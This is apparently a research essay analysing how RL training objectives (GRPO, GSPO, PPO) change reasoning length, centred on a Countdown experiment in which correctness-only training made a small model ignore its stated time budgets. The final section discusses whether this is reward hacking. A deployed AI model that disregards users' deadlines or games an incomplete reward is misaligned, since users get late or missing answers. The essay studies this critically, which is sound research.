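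Zichen Liu and others (2025) argued that this division encourages long wrong answers. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, omits it, but this doesn't undo the separate effect of a rollout cap. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the division alone doesn't establish that long wrong answers are encouraged. In their account, lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token reduces the loss when a response has a negative advantage, and raising that probability reduces the loss when the advantage is positive.

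The point about the sum is correct, but dividing by length still creates a bias. A response has only one end-of-sequence token, however long it is, and the division weakens the update to that token. A wrong response of 300 tokens therefore discourages stopping at its end ten times as strongly as a wrong response of 3,000 tokens with the same advantage. Under both accounts, wrong answers push towards longer responses and right answers towards shorter ones, so the overall effect depends on the balance between them.

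That balance can tip towards shorter responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared loss formulas by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with GRPO and with a related method, GSPO. They kept everything else the same, including the reward. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, so the loss formula alone can determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

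GSPO compares the old and new probabilities of a whole response, not of each token, but it still averages over the response's length. It also clips whole responses, which in the researchers' setup removed more wrong responses than right ones. The right ones, which bias the model towards brevity, therefore dominated the update.

The researchers then multiplied each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length, and called the result LUSPO. Responses grew to roughly one and a half times the length they reached under GSPO, and accuracy improved. If dividing by length were generally what makes responses long, cancelling it should have made them shorter.

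| Model | Method | Average length in tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% |

Liu and colleagues think the bias matters little for GRPO itself, because right and wrong responses contribute about equally to each update. They added to the outcome reward a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty of up to 0.3 for responses close to the cap. For the two models in the table, the penalty began at 28,672 tokens, far above the average lengths, so it probably affected few responses.

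The choice of training problems also affected response length. When the researchers trained the image-and-text model with GSPO on mostly scientific questions, its responses became much shorter, but they grew after the researchers added a set of mathematics problems. They explain that the mathematics problems need more complex reasoning, so longer answers earn the reward more often. But harder problems also produce more wrong answers, and by their own analysis the division then favours longer responses. This comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

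It isn't clear whether dividing by response length affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula published in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of a whole response and doesn't divide by its length, although DeepSeek's earlier version included that division. If the training code followed the published formula, this bias can't have lengthened R1-Zero's responses.

### Tokens written after the solution

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it also reinforces text that the model wrote after it had solved the problem. Such text is common. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* split responses to 500 MATH problems into steps and recorded the step at which the correct answer first appeared. All three models that the researchers tested carried on well past that step in more than half of the samples. A model with further reinforcement learning did no better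 in this respect than the model it came from, and neither did a generally stronger one. (Some of the extra steps may have been worthwhile checks.)

Reinforcing unnecessary tokens doesn't necessarily make them more common, because training also reinforces correct responses that stop promptly. Suppose a model that has found the solution keeps writing 80% of the time, stops 20% of the time, and is right either way. Of ten rollouts, eight reinforce continuing and two reinforce stopping. But each update's effect is proportional to one minus the probability of the choice it reinforces. The eight updates for continuing contribute 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the two for stopping contribute 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so they cancel.

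On average, then, uniform credit doesn't change the habit. In any single batch, chance can make it stronger or weaker, and the outcome reward doesn't correct the drift. This is a better explanation of why unnecessary text survives training than of why responses grow.

Training can also reinforce only the responses that the software samples. The same researchers tested a search that keeps several partial responses, ranks them by the average log-probability of their tokens, and stops when the end-of-thinking marker appears. On 100 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using an average of 3,419 tokens, and 92% right with the search, using 2,609. Ranking candidates by the probability of their latest token alone made responses even shorter, but accuracy fell to 79%.

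The researchers take this as evidence that models implicitly know when to stop. Some of the gain may come from the search itself, which examines many more candidates than ordinary sampling does. The result still shows that the model could produce shorter correct responses. Ordinary sampling often misses these responses because the end marker can have a fairly low probability at the best point to stop. GRPO then has no short correct response in the group to reinforce. The researchers added responses from a version of their search to the training rollouts, and report higher accuracy and shorter responses on several mathematics benchmarks.

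*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes editing the rollouts directly. When a response continues after reaching the answer, the method finds a suitable stopping place near where the answer emerged and deletes the thinking after it. It then adds the verified answer and regenerates the final text. If both the retained thinking and the new text pass their checks, the method adds the edited copy to the original's group with a higher preference. This gives GRPO a training signal in favour of stopping that the outcome reward alone doesn't provide.

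### Why right answers tend to be shorter

Fatemi and colleagues found that correct responses were shorter on average than wrong ones in all four models they measured, including the distilled model in the previous section. This is surprising if rewarding correct answers makes responses longer. The table gives the average lengths in tokens of right and wrong answers. MMLU-STEM consists of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

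| Model | MATH, right / wrong | AIME 2024, right / wrong | MMLU-STEM, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce this pattern. If a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of ten easy problems and solves nine, and uses 10,000 tokens on each of ten hard problems and solves three, its right answers average 3,250 tokens and its wrong ones 8,875, even though length makes no difference to accuracy on either kind of problem. This gap doesn't enter GRPO's comparisons, which are only between rollouts of the same problem.

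Comparisons of responses to the same problem also tend to favour shorter ones. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* cites two. Shrivastava and others found that in 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that received both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. Hassid and others found that the shortest responses from the model QwQ-32B were 2 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens. Neither result shows that the extra length caused the errors.

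If shorter rollouts of a problem succeed more often, though, GRPO makes them more likely, whatever the cause. Fatemi and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model on three sets of four AIME problems each, which it initially solved in 16% to 37.5% of attempts on average. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter under both PPO and GRPO.

They also trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with PPO on only eight MATH problems, without any length penalty. The smaller model's average response fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on the MATH test problems, and from 12,104 to 6,752 on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks and rose by 12.5 points on MMLU-STEM. The researchers describe accuracy as preserved or improved, which is true of the average over the four benchmarks only because of the gain on MMLU-STEM.

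### How much of the growth comes from the reward

Fatemi and colleagues argue that when a model fails, the loss first makes its responses longer. In their account, longer responses then sometimes reach correct answers, which the reward reinforces, so any gain in accuracy comes later. Their PPO experiment on four unsolved problems shows that growth can begin this way, at least while the value model's estimates are off.

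The reward is the most plausible main cause of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, though none of these experiments measures its percentage share. GRPO provides no learning signal on problems that the model always fails, and the printed formula doesn't divide by length. That removes the two loss effects that most clearly tend to lengthen wrong answers. The remaining explanation is the process Tsilivis and colleagues describe, in which a base model's occasional long solutions succeed more often than its short ones, so training makes them more common. R1-Zero's large gains on the hardest MATH problems are consistent with this.

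The experiments in which an outcome reward shortened responses don't contradict it, because they started with different kinds of model. Fatemi and colleagues began with models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and already wrote more than 10,000 tokens per AIME problem. R1-Zero began as a base model with no such training. Longer attempts could easily have succeeded more often at first and less often later, once responses had grown past a useful length. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the finished R1 model still overthinks simple questions.

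The reward probably explains less of the growth in response length late in training. If shorter rollouts of the same problem were already succeeding more often than longer ones, an outcome reward would have pushed length down, and any further growth would need another cause. Comparing the success rates of long and short rollouts of the same problem at successive stages of training would show when the shorter ones began to succeed more often.

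## The Countdown experiment: a model that kept to its time limit until it was trained for accuracy

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no time limit, so the growth in its responses can't show whether a correctness reward makes a model ignore one. Harsh Singh, a student at Stanford University, tested this more directly. He started with a small model that already adjusted its thinking to a deadline in the prompt, trained it with several rewards, and measured how well it still kept to the deadline. Some of the rewards also depended on good timing, but the simplest depended only on correct answers.

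Singh's account is a single-author course report from 2026 and hasn't been peer reviewed. The course web page, Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists a June 8 deadline for final reports and says the project counts for 35% of the grade. Singh shared the wider research project about equally with an undergraduate researcher who wasn't enrolled in the course.

### The Countdown puzzle

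In Countdown, the player must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given whole numbers. In Singh's version, the player must use each number exactly once. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), an earlier paper whose task setup Singh follows, describes the puzzle as a generalisation of the 24 Game, in which the target is always 24.

*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 86, 28, 13 and 31 and the target 96. One solution adds 86 and 28 to get 114, subtracts 13 from 31 to get 18, and then subtracts 18 from 114.

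A Countdown puzzle with four numbers has 1,152 possible search paths, according to *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). The player first chooses one of six pairs of numbers and one of four operations, which gives 24 options and leaves three numbers. The next choice has 12 options and the last has 4, for a total of 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. A first guess is therefore usually wrong, and a model with more time can try more paths.

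Checking a candidate solution takes only three operations, so Countdown resembles the earlier worked example in which the model recognises its own solution.

### A clock in the prompt

Singh used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model wrote its reasoning in chunks of at most 128 tokens. After each chunk it could answer or continue, up to a maximum of 16 chunks.

A simulator called hwprop converted the tokens into seconds by estimating how long an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, would take to generate them. Each token took about 35 milliseconds and a full chunk about 4.5 seconds, so the deadline was in effect a token limit expressed in seconds. Simulating the time kept training cheap and repeatable, but it left out the delays on a real server handling many requests at once.

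For each problem, Singh drew a random budget between 1 and 40 seconds, or roughly 30 to 1,140 tokens, and stated it in the prompt. After each chunk, the software added a message giving the time elapsed and the time remaining, such as 8.5 seconds elapsed and 3.5 remaining. When time had nearly run out, it also told the model to answer. Budgets below 4.5 seconds, about 9% of the range, could run out before the first message arrived.

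To pace itself, the model only had to read the message and follow the instruction, so it didn't need an internal sense of time. Results can differ when models have to check the time themselves. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested larger Qwen3 models that had to call a timer tool to find out how much time had passed, and the length of their reasoning barely changed with the time budget.

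(Singh describes his study, to his knowledge, as the first to use reinforcement learning to teach a model to keep to a budget in seconds. Ma and colleagues had already described training of this kind in January 2026.)

### How Singh measured pacing

Singh tested each version of the model on the same 498 problems, which he had kept out of training. An exact arithmetic solver checked every answer. He rescored every version this way after finding that the rewards recorded for two early versions were unreliable.

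His main measure of pacing was r, the Pearson correlation between the time at which the model answered and the stated budget. r is close to +1 if the model consistently takes longer when it has a larger budget, and close to 0 if its answer time is unrelated to the budget. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in answer times explained by a straight-line relationship with the budget, so an r of 0.79 corresponds to about 62%.

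A high r doesn't mean the model meets its deadlines. A model that always took twice its budget would have an r of +1 and would be late every time. Singh therefore also reported the ratio of answer time to budget, along with accuracy and the share of problems the model answered at all.

He calculated r only over the problems that the model answered, so r would not show whether a model was more likely to run on without answering when its budget was large.

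### Before and after training

The model initially paced itself well but solved few puzzles. Singh then trained it with GRPO for 500 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Each group contained 16 rollouts of one problem, all with the same stated budget. The training changed only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter.

| Measure | Before training | After training on correctness only |
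|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15% | 55% |
| Problems answered | 100% | 58% |
| Correlation r | +0.79 | −0.01 |
| Answer time with a 9.9-second budget, in one case | 14.3 seconds | 39.5 seconds |

Training more than tripled the model's accuracy, but its answer time was no longer related to its budget. It also failed to answer 42% of the problems because it was still thinking when it ran out of room.

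In the table's example, the model had to combine 29, 10, 8 and 21. If both models' chunks were full length, the untrained model passed the deadline during its third chunk and answered soon after the first message showing that time was up, while the trained model received six such messages before it answered. Singh doesn't give the target or say whether either answer was right, so the example shows the overrun but not whether the extra time helped.

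After training, the model took 4.3 times its budget on average. This figure averages the ratio of time to budget, so small budgets can inflate it. A 30-second answer takes 15 times a 2-second budget but fits within a 40-second one. If the test budgets were spread evenly from 1 to 40 seconds and the model's time didn't depend on them, an average ratio of 4.3 would correspond to an average time of about 45 seconds, a little over twice the middle budget of 20.5 seconds.

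### How the reward wore away the habit

The stopping argument predicts this loss. A hypothetical group of 16 rollouts shows how GRPO could put pressure on the model to run late.

Suppose the budget is 10 seconds and there are 16 rollouts. Twelve answer near the deadline, and one of them is right. The other four run well past it, and two of them are right. The average reward is 3/16, or 0.1875, and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +2.08 and each wrong one about −0.48.

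The advantages of the twelve punctual rollouts add up to about −3.2, and those of the four late ones to about +3.2. The update therefore makes the model less likely to answer near the deadline and more likely to continue, even though the most common late behaviour in the group had at most an even chance of success. Over many such groups, the model learns to keep searching.

The process can start only if some rollouts are late, and the untrained model sometimes ran over its budget, as in the 9.9-second case.

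### A deadline without consequences

Neither the reward nor the software enforced the stated budget. Singh deliberately turned off his system's optional hard cutoff. A cutoff would have ended long rollouts early when the budget was small, so answer times would have tracked the budget even if the model had learned nothing about pacing.

The model had to stop only when it filled its context of 2,048 tokens, which held the prompt and clock messages as well as its reasoning. Singh estimates that this took about 50 to 72 seconds. The largest stated budget was 40 seconds, so the model always had more time than the prompt claimed. Its training rewarded it for using that time and never penalised it for being late.

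The experiment therefore shows that the model stopped following an instruction it could ignore without penalty, but not that it lost the ability to follow one. Singh writes that reinforcement learning makes the model "un-learn" pacing, but r would be near zero whether the model had lost the ability to pace itself or had just stopped using it. If training had cut the model off at the stated budget, late answers would have received no reward, and the model might well have behaved differently.

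Singh's accuracy figures also include late answers, because there was no cutoff. Suppose all the trained model's correct answers took 30 seconds. Only about a quarter of budgets between 1 and 40 seconds allow that much time, so the model would answer about 14% of problems both correctly and on time. The untrained model got a similar share right, 15%, though some of those answers were probably late too. For a user with a firm deadline, the improvement could be much smaller than 40 percentage points.

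*Engagement Process* (2026) reports a similar gap in another experiment. With a stated budget of 1,000 tokens, a model trained for correctness solved 78.6% of problems, but it solved only 28.4% without exceeding the budget.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning. The untrained model followed an instruction to answer before time ran out, so it often answered before finding a solution. If the prompt had set no deadline and the model had searched until its context was full, its accuracy might have been considerably higher without any training. Singh's results don't include this comparison.

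### Solving, then stopping

Singh describes the trained model's behaviour as "solve-then-stop", meaning that it answers at about the time it would naturally find a solution, whatever the budget, and never answers if it doesn't find one. His results support a weaker conclusion than his claim that a correctness reward pushes the model to spend its whole budget.

Training seems to have taught the model to withhold an answer until it had one that worked. Before training, it answered every problem and got 85% of them wrong. After training, it answered 58% of the problems and got 55% of all problems right, so about 95% of the answers it gave were correct.

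As in the earlier worked example, a correctness reward favours searching until the puzzle is solved. A wrong answer and no answer both earned zero, so the model gained nothing by giving up on a puzzle it couldn't solve. Giving up would have saved time, but the reward didn't depend on time. The 42% of problems without an answer are the ones on which the model used all its available time.

The model could have done slightly better by guessing just before its context filled up, because a wrong guess scored no worse than no answer and the guess might be right. But the clock messages counted down to the stated budget, not the context limit, so the model had no clear warning of when to guess. Such guesses would also almost never have been right, leaving GRPO very few successes to reinforce.

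Whether the missing answers matter depends on how the model is used. Someone who would act on a wrong answer may prefer no answer. But a user who asked for a reply within 10 seconds would have waited close to a minute and received nothing.

The solve-then-stop pattern also explains how r could fall to zero even if the model didn't always think for the same length of time. Singh assigned budgets at random, so a hard puzzle was as likely to have a short budget as a long one. If a puzzle's difficulty determines how long the model thinks, its answer times will vary a great deal but won't be correlated with the budget.

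### Different prompts and single runs

The comparison between the untrained model and the correctness-only run has a possible flaw. Singh's results table gives the untrained model a "remaining-budget prompt" and the trained one a "strict prompt". He describes a strict version that supplies the same time information after each chunk but leaves out the instruction to answer when time is nearly up. A model without that instruction might run late even if training hadn't changed its behaviour. (He also writes that all the main results used the remaining-budget prompt, so it isn't certain that the two runs differed in this way.)

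Singh's other runs suggest that the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole change. In one, he took a version of the model that tracked its budget even more closely (r = +0.90) and trained it further on correctness alone. Its r fell to −0.02, and it answered only 39% of the problems. He lists no prompt change for this run.

The runs that also rewarded timing support the same conclusion. With a small timing bonus, the model stopped pacing itself, but with a larger one it kept closely to its budget. Singh describes these runs as a test of different bonus sizes, so the prompt shouldn't explain why their results differ. Testing the untrained model with the strict prompt would show how much the missing instruction matters.

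Chance in the test can't explain the results either, because with 498 problems the standard error of each accuracy figure is only about two percentage points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Singh ran each setting only once. A second run with a different random seed might reach a different accuracy or leave a different share of problems unanswered. The loss of pacing is less likely to be due to chance in a single run, since it also appeared when he started from the better-paced model.

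This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. Singh acknowledges that the conflict between accuracy and timing may differ on tasks where extra thinking helps less. Countdown is close to the most favourable case for the argument that rewarding only correct answers discourages stopping, because more search can find a solution and a quick check can keep the model from losing one it has found.

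## The Countdown experiment: attempts to keep both accuracy and timing

Besides training the Countdown model on correctness alone, Singh trained it with rewards that depended partly on timing, to see whether it could become accurate without losing its pacing. Every run achieved either accuracy or pacing, but not both. He concluded that rewarding correctness pushes a model to use up its time so strongly that a timing bonus isn't enough to stop it, but his figures support a narrower conclusion.

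In the formulas below, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, t is the time at which the model answers, and T is the stated budget.

### Paying less for late answers

The project's original reward multiplied correctness by a measure of timeliness:

R = c × f, with f = min(1, T/t)

A right answer within the budget earns 1, and a late one earns less the later it comes. With a budget of 10 seconds, a right answer earns 0.5 at 20 seconds and 0.25 at 40. A wrong answer always earns 0.

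After 500 training steps, the model answered 78% of the problems and its accuracy was 41%. It took 2.8 times its budget on average, a smaller overrun than that of the model trained on correctness alone. But the correlation r between its answer times and its budgets had fallen from +0.79 to +0.16, so its answer times were only weakly related to the limit.

Singh blames the multiplication for mixing the two objectives. A wrong answer gets no reward whether it is on time or late, so the model has no incentive to answer on time when it has no solution.

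If the model hasn't solved the puzzle by the deadline, it does better to continue, because a guess would almost certainly be wrong and earn nothing, while a solution found at four times the budget would still earn 0.25. The best policy is therefore still to solve the puzzle and then stop, whatever the budget, which would give an r close to zero.

### Adding a bonus for being on time

Singh then separated the two terms:

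R = c + λf

Here λ is the size of the timing bonus (unrelated to the λ in PPO). A wrong answer now earns λ if it is on time, so the reward encourages the model to answer by the deadline even without a solution.

With λ at 0.10 and 0.15, accuracy reached 39% and 50%, but r was −0.09 and −0.06, so the model no longer paced itself. With λ at 0.30, r rose to +0.90, higher than before training. The model answered every problem, using about 90% of its budget on average, but got only 17% right. Singh calls this a knife-edge, with the threshold between 0.15 and 0.30.

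A hypothetical case suggests why the size of the bonus could matter so much. A model reaches the end of its 10-second budget without a solution. If it answers immediately, it receives the full bonus, λ. If it searches until 40 seconds, it receives only a quarter of the bonus, so the extra search raises its expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds 0.75λ. This threshold is 7.5% when λ is 0.10, about 11% when λ is 0.15, and 22.5% when λ is 0.30.

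A model that solves 15% of its puzzles might well exceed the first two thresholds but not the third. With λ at 0.30, training would then discourage late searches from the start and give the model little practice at the long searches that made the other versions accurate. A more skilled model could gain by running late under the same reward.

### A window around the deadline

With the simple bonus, an answer after one second earns as much as one given just before the deadline. Singh therefore tried a bonus that peaks when the answer comes exactly at the deadline. He kept the form R = c + λf, with λ at 0.30, but changed f to

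f = exp[−((t − T) / (σT))²]

σ sets how quickly the bonus falls from its peak. For late answers, it was 0.10 in every run. With a budget of 20 seconds, an answer 2 seconds late would get 37% of the bonus, and one 4 seconds late would get only 2%. A full chunk of reasoning took about 4.5 seconds, so the model would have needed shorter chunks to hit this window reliably.

He tried σ values of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10 for early answers. Pacing was preserved at 0.25 and 0.10 (r = +0.92 and +0.88), with accuracy of 17% and 21%. At 0.17, the model reached 34% accuracy, but r was −0.19. On a plot of answer time against budget, this model appears to answer later when it has less time.

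Singh warns against drawing conclusions from that slope. For budgets averaging 5.4 seconds, the model's median answer time was 42 seconds, but the middle half of its times ranged from 19 to 55 seconds. A line through the medians hides that spread. Across all budgets, the median was about 23 seconds, and he concludes that answer time didn't depend on the budget.

He also attributes the difference between the middle run and its neighbours to chance, because he ran each setting once, with the same random seed. He further argues that steadily changing σ can't produce a reversal in the middle of its range. That claim is too strong, because training can respond irregularly to changes in a setting. But he is right not to credit the result to σ based on one run per setting.

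The same caution applies to the apparent sharp threshold between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.30. The middle run also used λ = 0.30, but its model didn't pace itself. If chance can determine whether a model trained with that bonus keeps its pacing, three single runs can't locate a threshold in that range.

### Teaching pacing first

Singh also tried training in two stages. He took the model that had learned to pace itself with λ = 0.30, then trained it on correctness alone. A KL penalty with coefficient β discouraged it from moving away from its first-stage behaviour.

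| β | Accuracy | Problems answered | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 17% | 100% | +0.90 |
| 0 | 33% | 39% | −0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 25% | 79% | +0.03 |
| 0.001 | 34% | 46% | +0.02 |
| 0.01 | 35% | 44% | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 45% | −0.04 |

Pacing disappeared at every strength of KL penalty tested. Singh concludes that the correctness gradient overwhelms even an explicit pull back towards pacing. But the strongest penalty gave almost the same results as no penalty, which suggests that the penalty had little effect. A strong enough penalty would keep the model from changing, so the experiment doesn't support the claim in his abstract that KL penalties fail at any strength.

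The penalty may be weak because of how the trainer calculates it. Suppose the first-stage model would answer at a certain point with 95% probability, and the new model would continue with 95% probability. This difference adds about 2.65 to the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.26 if the trainer sums it over the whole response, but less than 0.0003 if the trainer averages it over 1,000 tokens, as the formula in *DeepSeekMath* does. A model can end up answering very late by changing only a few such decisions. Singh doesn't say which calculation he used.

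*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a penalty that compares how often two models reach each situation, rather than the usual penalty, which compares the choices they make. In the paper's experiments, which included traffic control and language-model training, the new penalty preserved the intended behaviour better than the usual one. Nobody has tried it on Countdown, but it might suit this problem because the pacing model rarely reaches situations far past a deadline.

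### Two groups of outcomes

Singh sorts his results into two groups he calls basins. In the pacing group, r is between 0.79 and 0.92 and accuracy is between 15% and 21%. In the correctness group, accuracy is higher and r is close to zero. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives the share of the model's answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Problems answered | r | Answers that were right |
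|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | +0.79 | 15% |
| Bonus, λ = 0.30 | 17% | 100% | +0.90 | 17% |
| Window, σ = 0.25 | 17% | 100% | +0.92 | 17% |
| Window, σ = 0.10 | 21% | 100% | +0.88 | 21% |
| Window, σ = 0.17 | 34% | 96% | −0.19 | 35% |
| Bonus, λ = 0.10 | 39% | 52% | −0.09 | 75% |
| Multiplied reward | 41% | 78% | +0.16 | 53% |
| Bonus, λ = 0.15 | 50% | 58% | −0.06 | 86% |
| Correctness only | 55% | 58% | −0.01 | 95% |

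No run in his results combined an accuracy above 21% with an r above 0.16. The two-stage run with β at 0.0001 reached 25% accuracy, although he describes the range between 21% and 32% as empty.

His term "solve-then-stop" also doesn't fit the whole correctness group. It describes the model trained on correctness alone, but the model from the middle window run answered almost every problem and was usually wrong. That model had stopped following the budget but hadn't learned to withhold bad answers.

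Training length also differed. The correctness-only and multiplied-reward runs lasted 500 steps, while the bonus and window runs lasted 200. The pacing models might have become more accurate with more training.

### Testing the "standing gradient"

Singh argues that any reward that ultimately depends on correctness will always push the model to spend its whole time budget, because more time can only help on a search task. He writes that a solution must therefore make pacing "competitive with, not merely additive to, correctness".

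His first claim describes the correctness-only and multiplied rewards fairly well, except that a model has no reason to keep going after it has solved the puzzle. It doesn't hold for every reward that includes correctness, because a large enough additive bonus can compete with correctness. With such a bonus, the gradient at the deadline favours answering whenever the model would lose more of the bonus by continuing than it could expect to gain in accuracy. Three of the four single-stage runs with λ at 0.30 kept their pacing.

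It is doubtful that a λ of 0.30 was large enough, based on a calculation that Singh doesn't make. The pacing model trained with the simple bonus could earn at most 0.17 for accuracy and 0.30 for timing, or 0.47 in total. The model trained with λ at 0.15 got 50% of problems right, so it would earn 0.50 for accuracy plus part of the timing bonus. If all its responses took 60 seconds, f would average about 0.34 over the stated budgets, and its total with λ at 0.30 would be about 0.60.

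The pacing model therefore probably wasn't the best policy for the reward it was trained on. Training may have kept the model close to its original behaviour because the first steps away from it didn't increase the reward, even though a much more accurate model that ignored the deadline would have received more. On the same assumptions, the pacing model would score higher than that model only if λ exceeded about 0.5, and none of the runs used a bonus that large.

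Experiments on mathematics also show that early results with two rewards can mislead. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, though under ordinary GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps. The 200-step pacing runs on Countdown may have ended before any similar improvement.

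These researchers also found that changing a reward's weight can have little effect until it passes some threshold. When they cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, their 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit about as often as before. When they cut it to 0.25, the model exceeded the limit clearly more often on hard problems. Such sharp thresholds also occur outside Countdown.

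They had more success when, as with the multiplied Countdown reward, the model could earn a length reward only if its answer was right. With their own variant of GRPO, this reward raised accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The limit was the same for every problem, so these results don't show whether a model can adjust to a changing budget.

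### The untested time cost

The reward that Singh considers most promising is one he built but didn't test for pacing. It subtracts a time cost that depends on how many rollouts in the group are right:

R = c − kρ × max(0, t − T) / t_max

Here ρ is the share of the group's rollouts that are right, k (γ in his notation) sets the strength of the penalty, and t_max scales the delay. If 12 of 16 rollouts solve a puzzle, ρ is 0.75, and the penalty for the same delay is six times as large as on a puzzle that only two rollouts solve. This is meant to discourage delay on puzzles the model can already solve, while leaving it free to search on those it can't.

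On puzzles that no rollout solves, ρ is zero, so there is no penalty for lateness. A solve-then-stop model runs longest on these puzzles, so the penalty might make it faster on easy puzzles but still leave a user waiting on the hardest ones. Elsewhere in his report, Singh describes the penalty as proportional to all of t, not just the delay past T. That version would encourage speed in general and give the model no reason to take longer when its budget is larger.

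### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

The deadline itself causes some loss of accuracy, whatever the reward. None of the Countdown runs measured the best accuracy attainable within the stated budgets, so it isn't clear how far the pacing models fell short of it.

A rough estimate suggests that the pacing models may have been close to the highest accuracy possible within their time budgets. Suppose a model finds solutions at a steady rate and solves 55% of puzzles within 60 seconds, about as well as the model trained on correctness alone. If it had to stop at budgets spread evenly from 1 to 40 seconds, it would solve about 23%. The best pacing model got 21% right, though some of its answers were probably late. The 23% figure isn't a firm ceiling, because the real rate of success may not be steady and training under a deadline might teach a model to search more efficiently. Still, the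 empty region of high accuracy and close pacing that Singh hoped to reach may be mostly unattainable for this model with these budgets.

The bonus formula gives some support to this view. When all the rollouts in a group are on time, they all get the same simple bonus, so it cancels out of their advantages and only correctness distinguishes them. Training should then keep improving accuracy within the deadline, but in the run with λ at 0.30, accuracy rose only from 15% to 17%. The short training run or a shortage of right answers to reinforce could also explain the small gain.

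Two experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. One is to cut off the most accurate model's responses at each stated budget and count the right answers already given. The other is to train a model with the same cutoff, so it can learn whatever methods work best in the time allowed.

On other tasks, training has improved timing and accuracy together. Ma and colleagues first taught Qwen3-8B to use a timer by showing it examples, then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. With a budget set at three quarters of the model's usual time, the model trained only on examples finished 46.7% of AIME problems on time. Further training on correctness reduced this to 33.3%, while training that gave no reward for late answers raised it to 53.3%. If the test used one year's 30 problems, as the percentages suggest, the drop was only four problems and the gain only two. The model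 trained with no reward for late answers also solved more AIME problems correctly within the limit than the original Qwen3-8B, 33.3% against 26.7%.

This makes it unlikely that the loss of timing under correctness training is unique to Countdown. It also shows that a model can sometimes improve in both accuracy and timing if it uses its time badly before training. The Countdown model was already close to its deadlines before training, so it had less to gain from better timing.

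### Whether losing an unrewarded habit is reward hacking

Singh calls the loss of pacing an analogue of reward hacking. Researchers use that term in at least two senses. In the narrow sense, a model exploits a loophole and gets a high reward without doing the task. The broader sense covers any case where training on an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the standard the designer cares about.

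Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize the broader idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises one while lowering the other. In their example, a designer wants a robot to clean three equally important rooms but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores better than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the designer would rather have those two rooms clean. An incomplete reward doesn't always cause this problem. If the designer rewards the robot for two of the three rooms, no choice of rooms scores higher on the reward but lower on the designer's standard.

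Laidlaw and colleagues add a threshold to the definition of reward hacking. The reward must track the designer's standard reasonably well in a model's ordinary behaviour, and training on that reward must leave the model worse by that standard than it was at the start.

By this test, whether training helped on Countdown depends on how much the deadline matters. If only accuracy counts, the model improved greatly. Suppose instead that the designer scores a model by its accuracy plus a weight times the timeliness measure f. If the untrained model was always on time and every response from the trained model took 60 seconds, training raised accuracy by 0.40 and lowered timeliness by about 0.66. The trained model then scores worse than the untrained one if the weight is above about 0.6. A user who can't use late answers at all might set the weight higher than that.

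The Countdown model found real solutions, which an exact solver checked, so it didn't hack its reward in the narrow sense. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) distinguish such hacking from "negative side effects", which arise when designers leave something that matters out of the reward. In their mathematical model, several things the designer values compete for limited resources, and the reward covers only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, it drives everything left out to its lowest possible level. Punctuality fits this pattern on unsolved puzzles, where the Countdown model used all the time available, but less well on solved ones, where more time no longer improved the reward and the model stopped.

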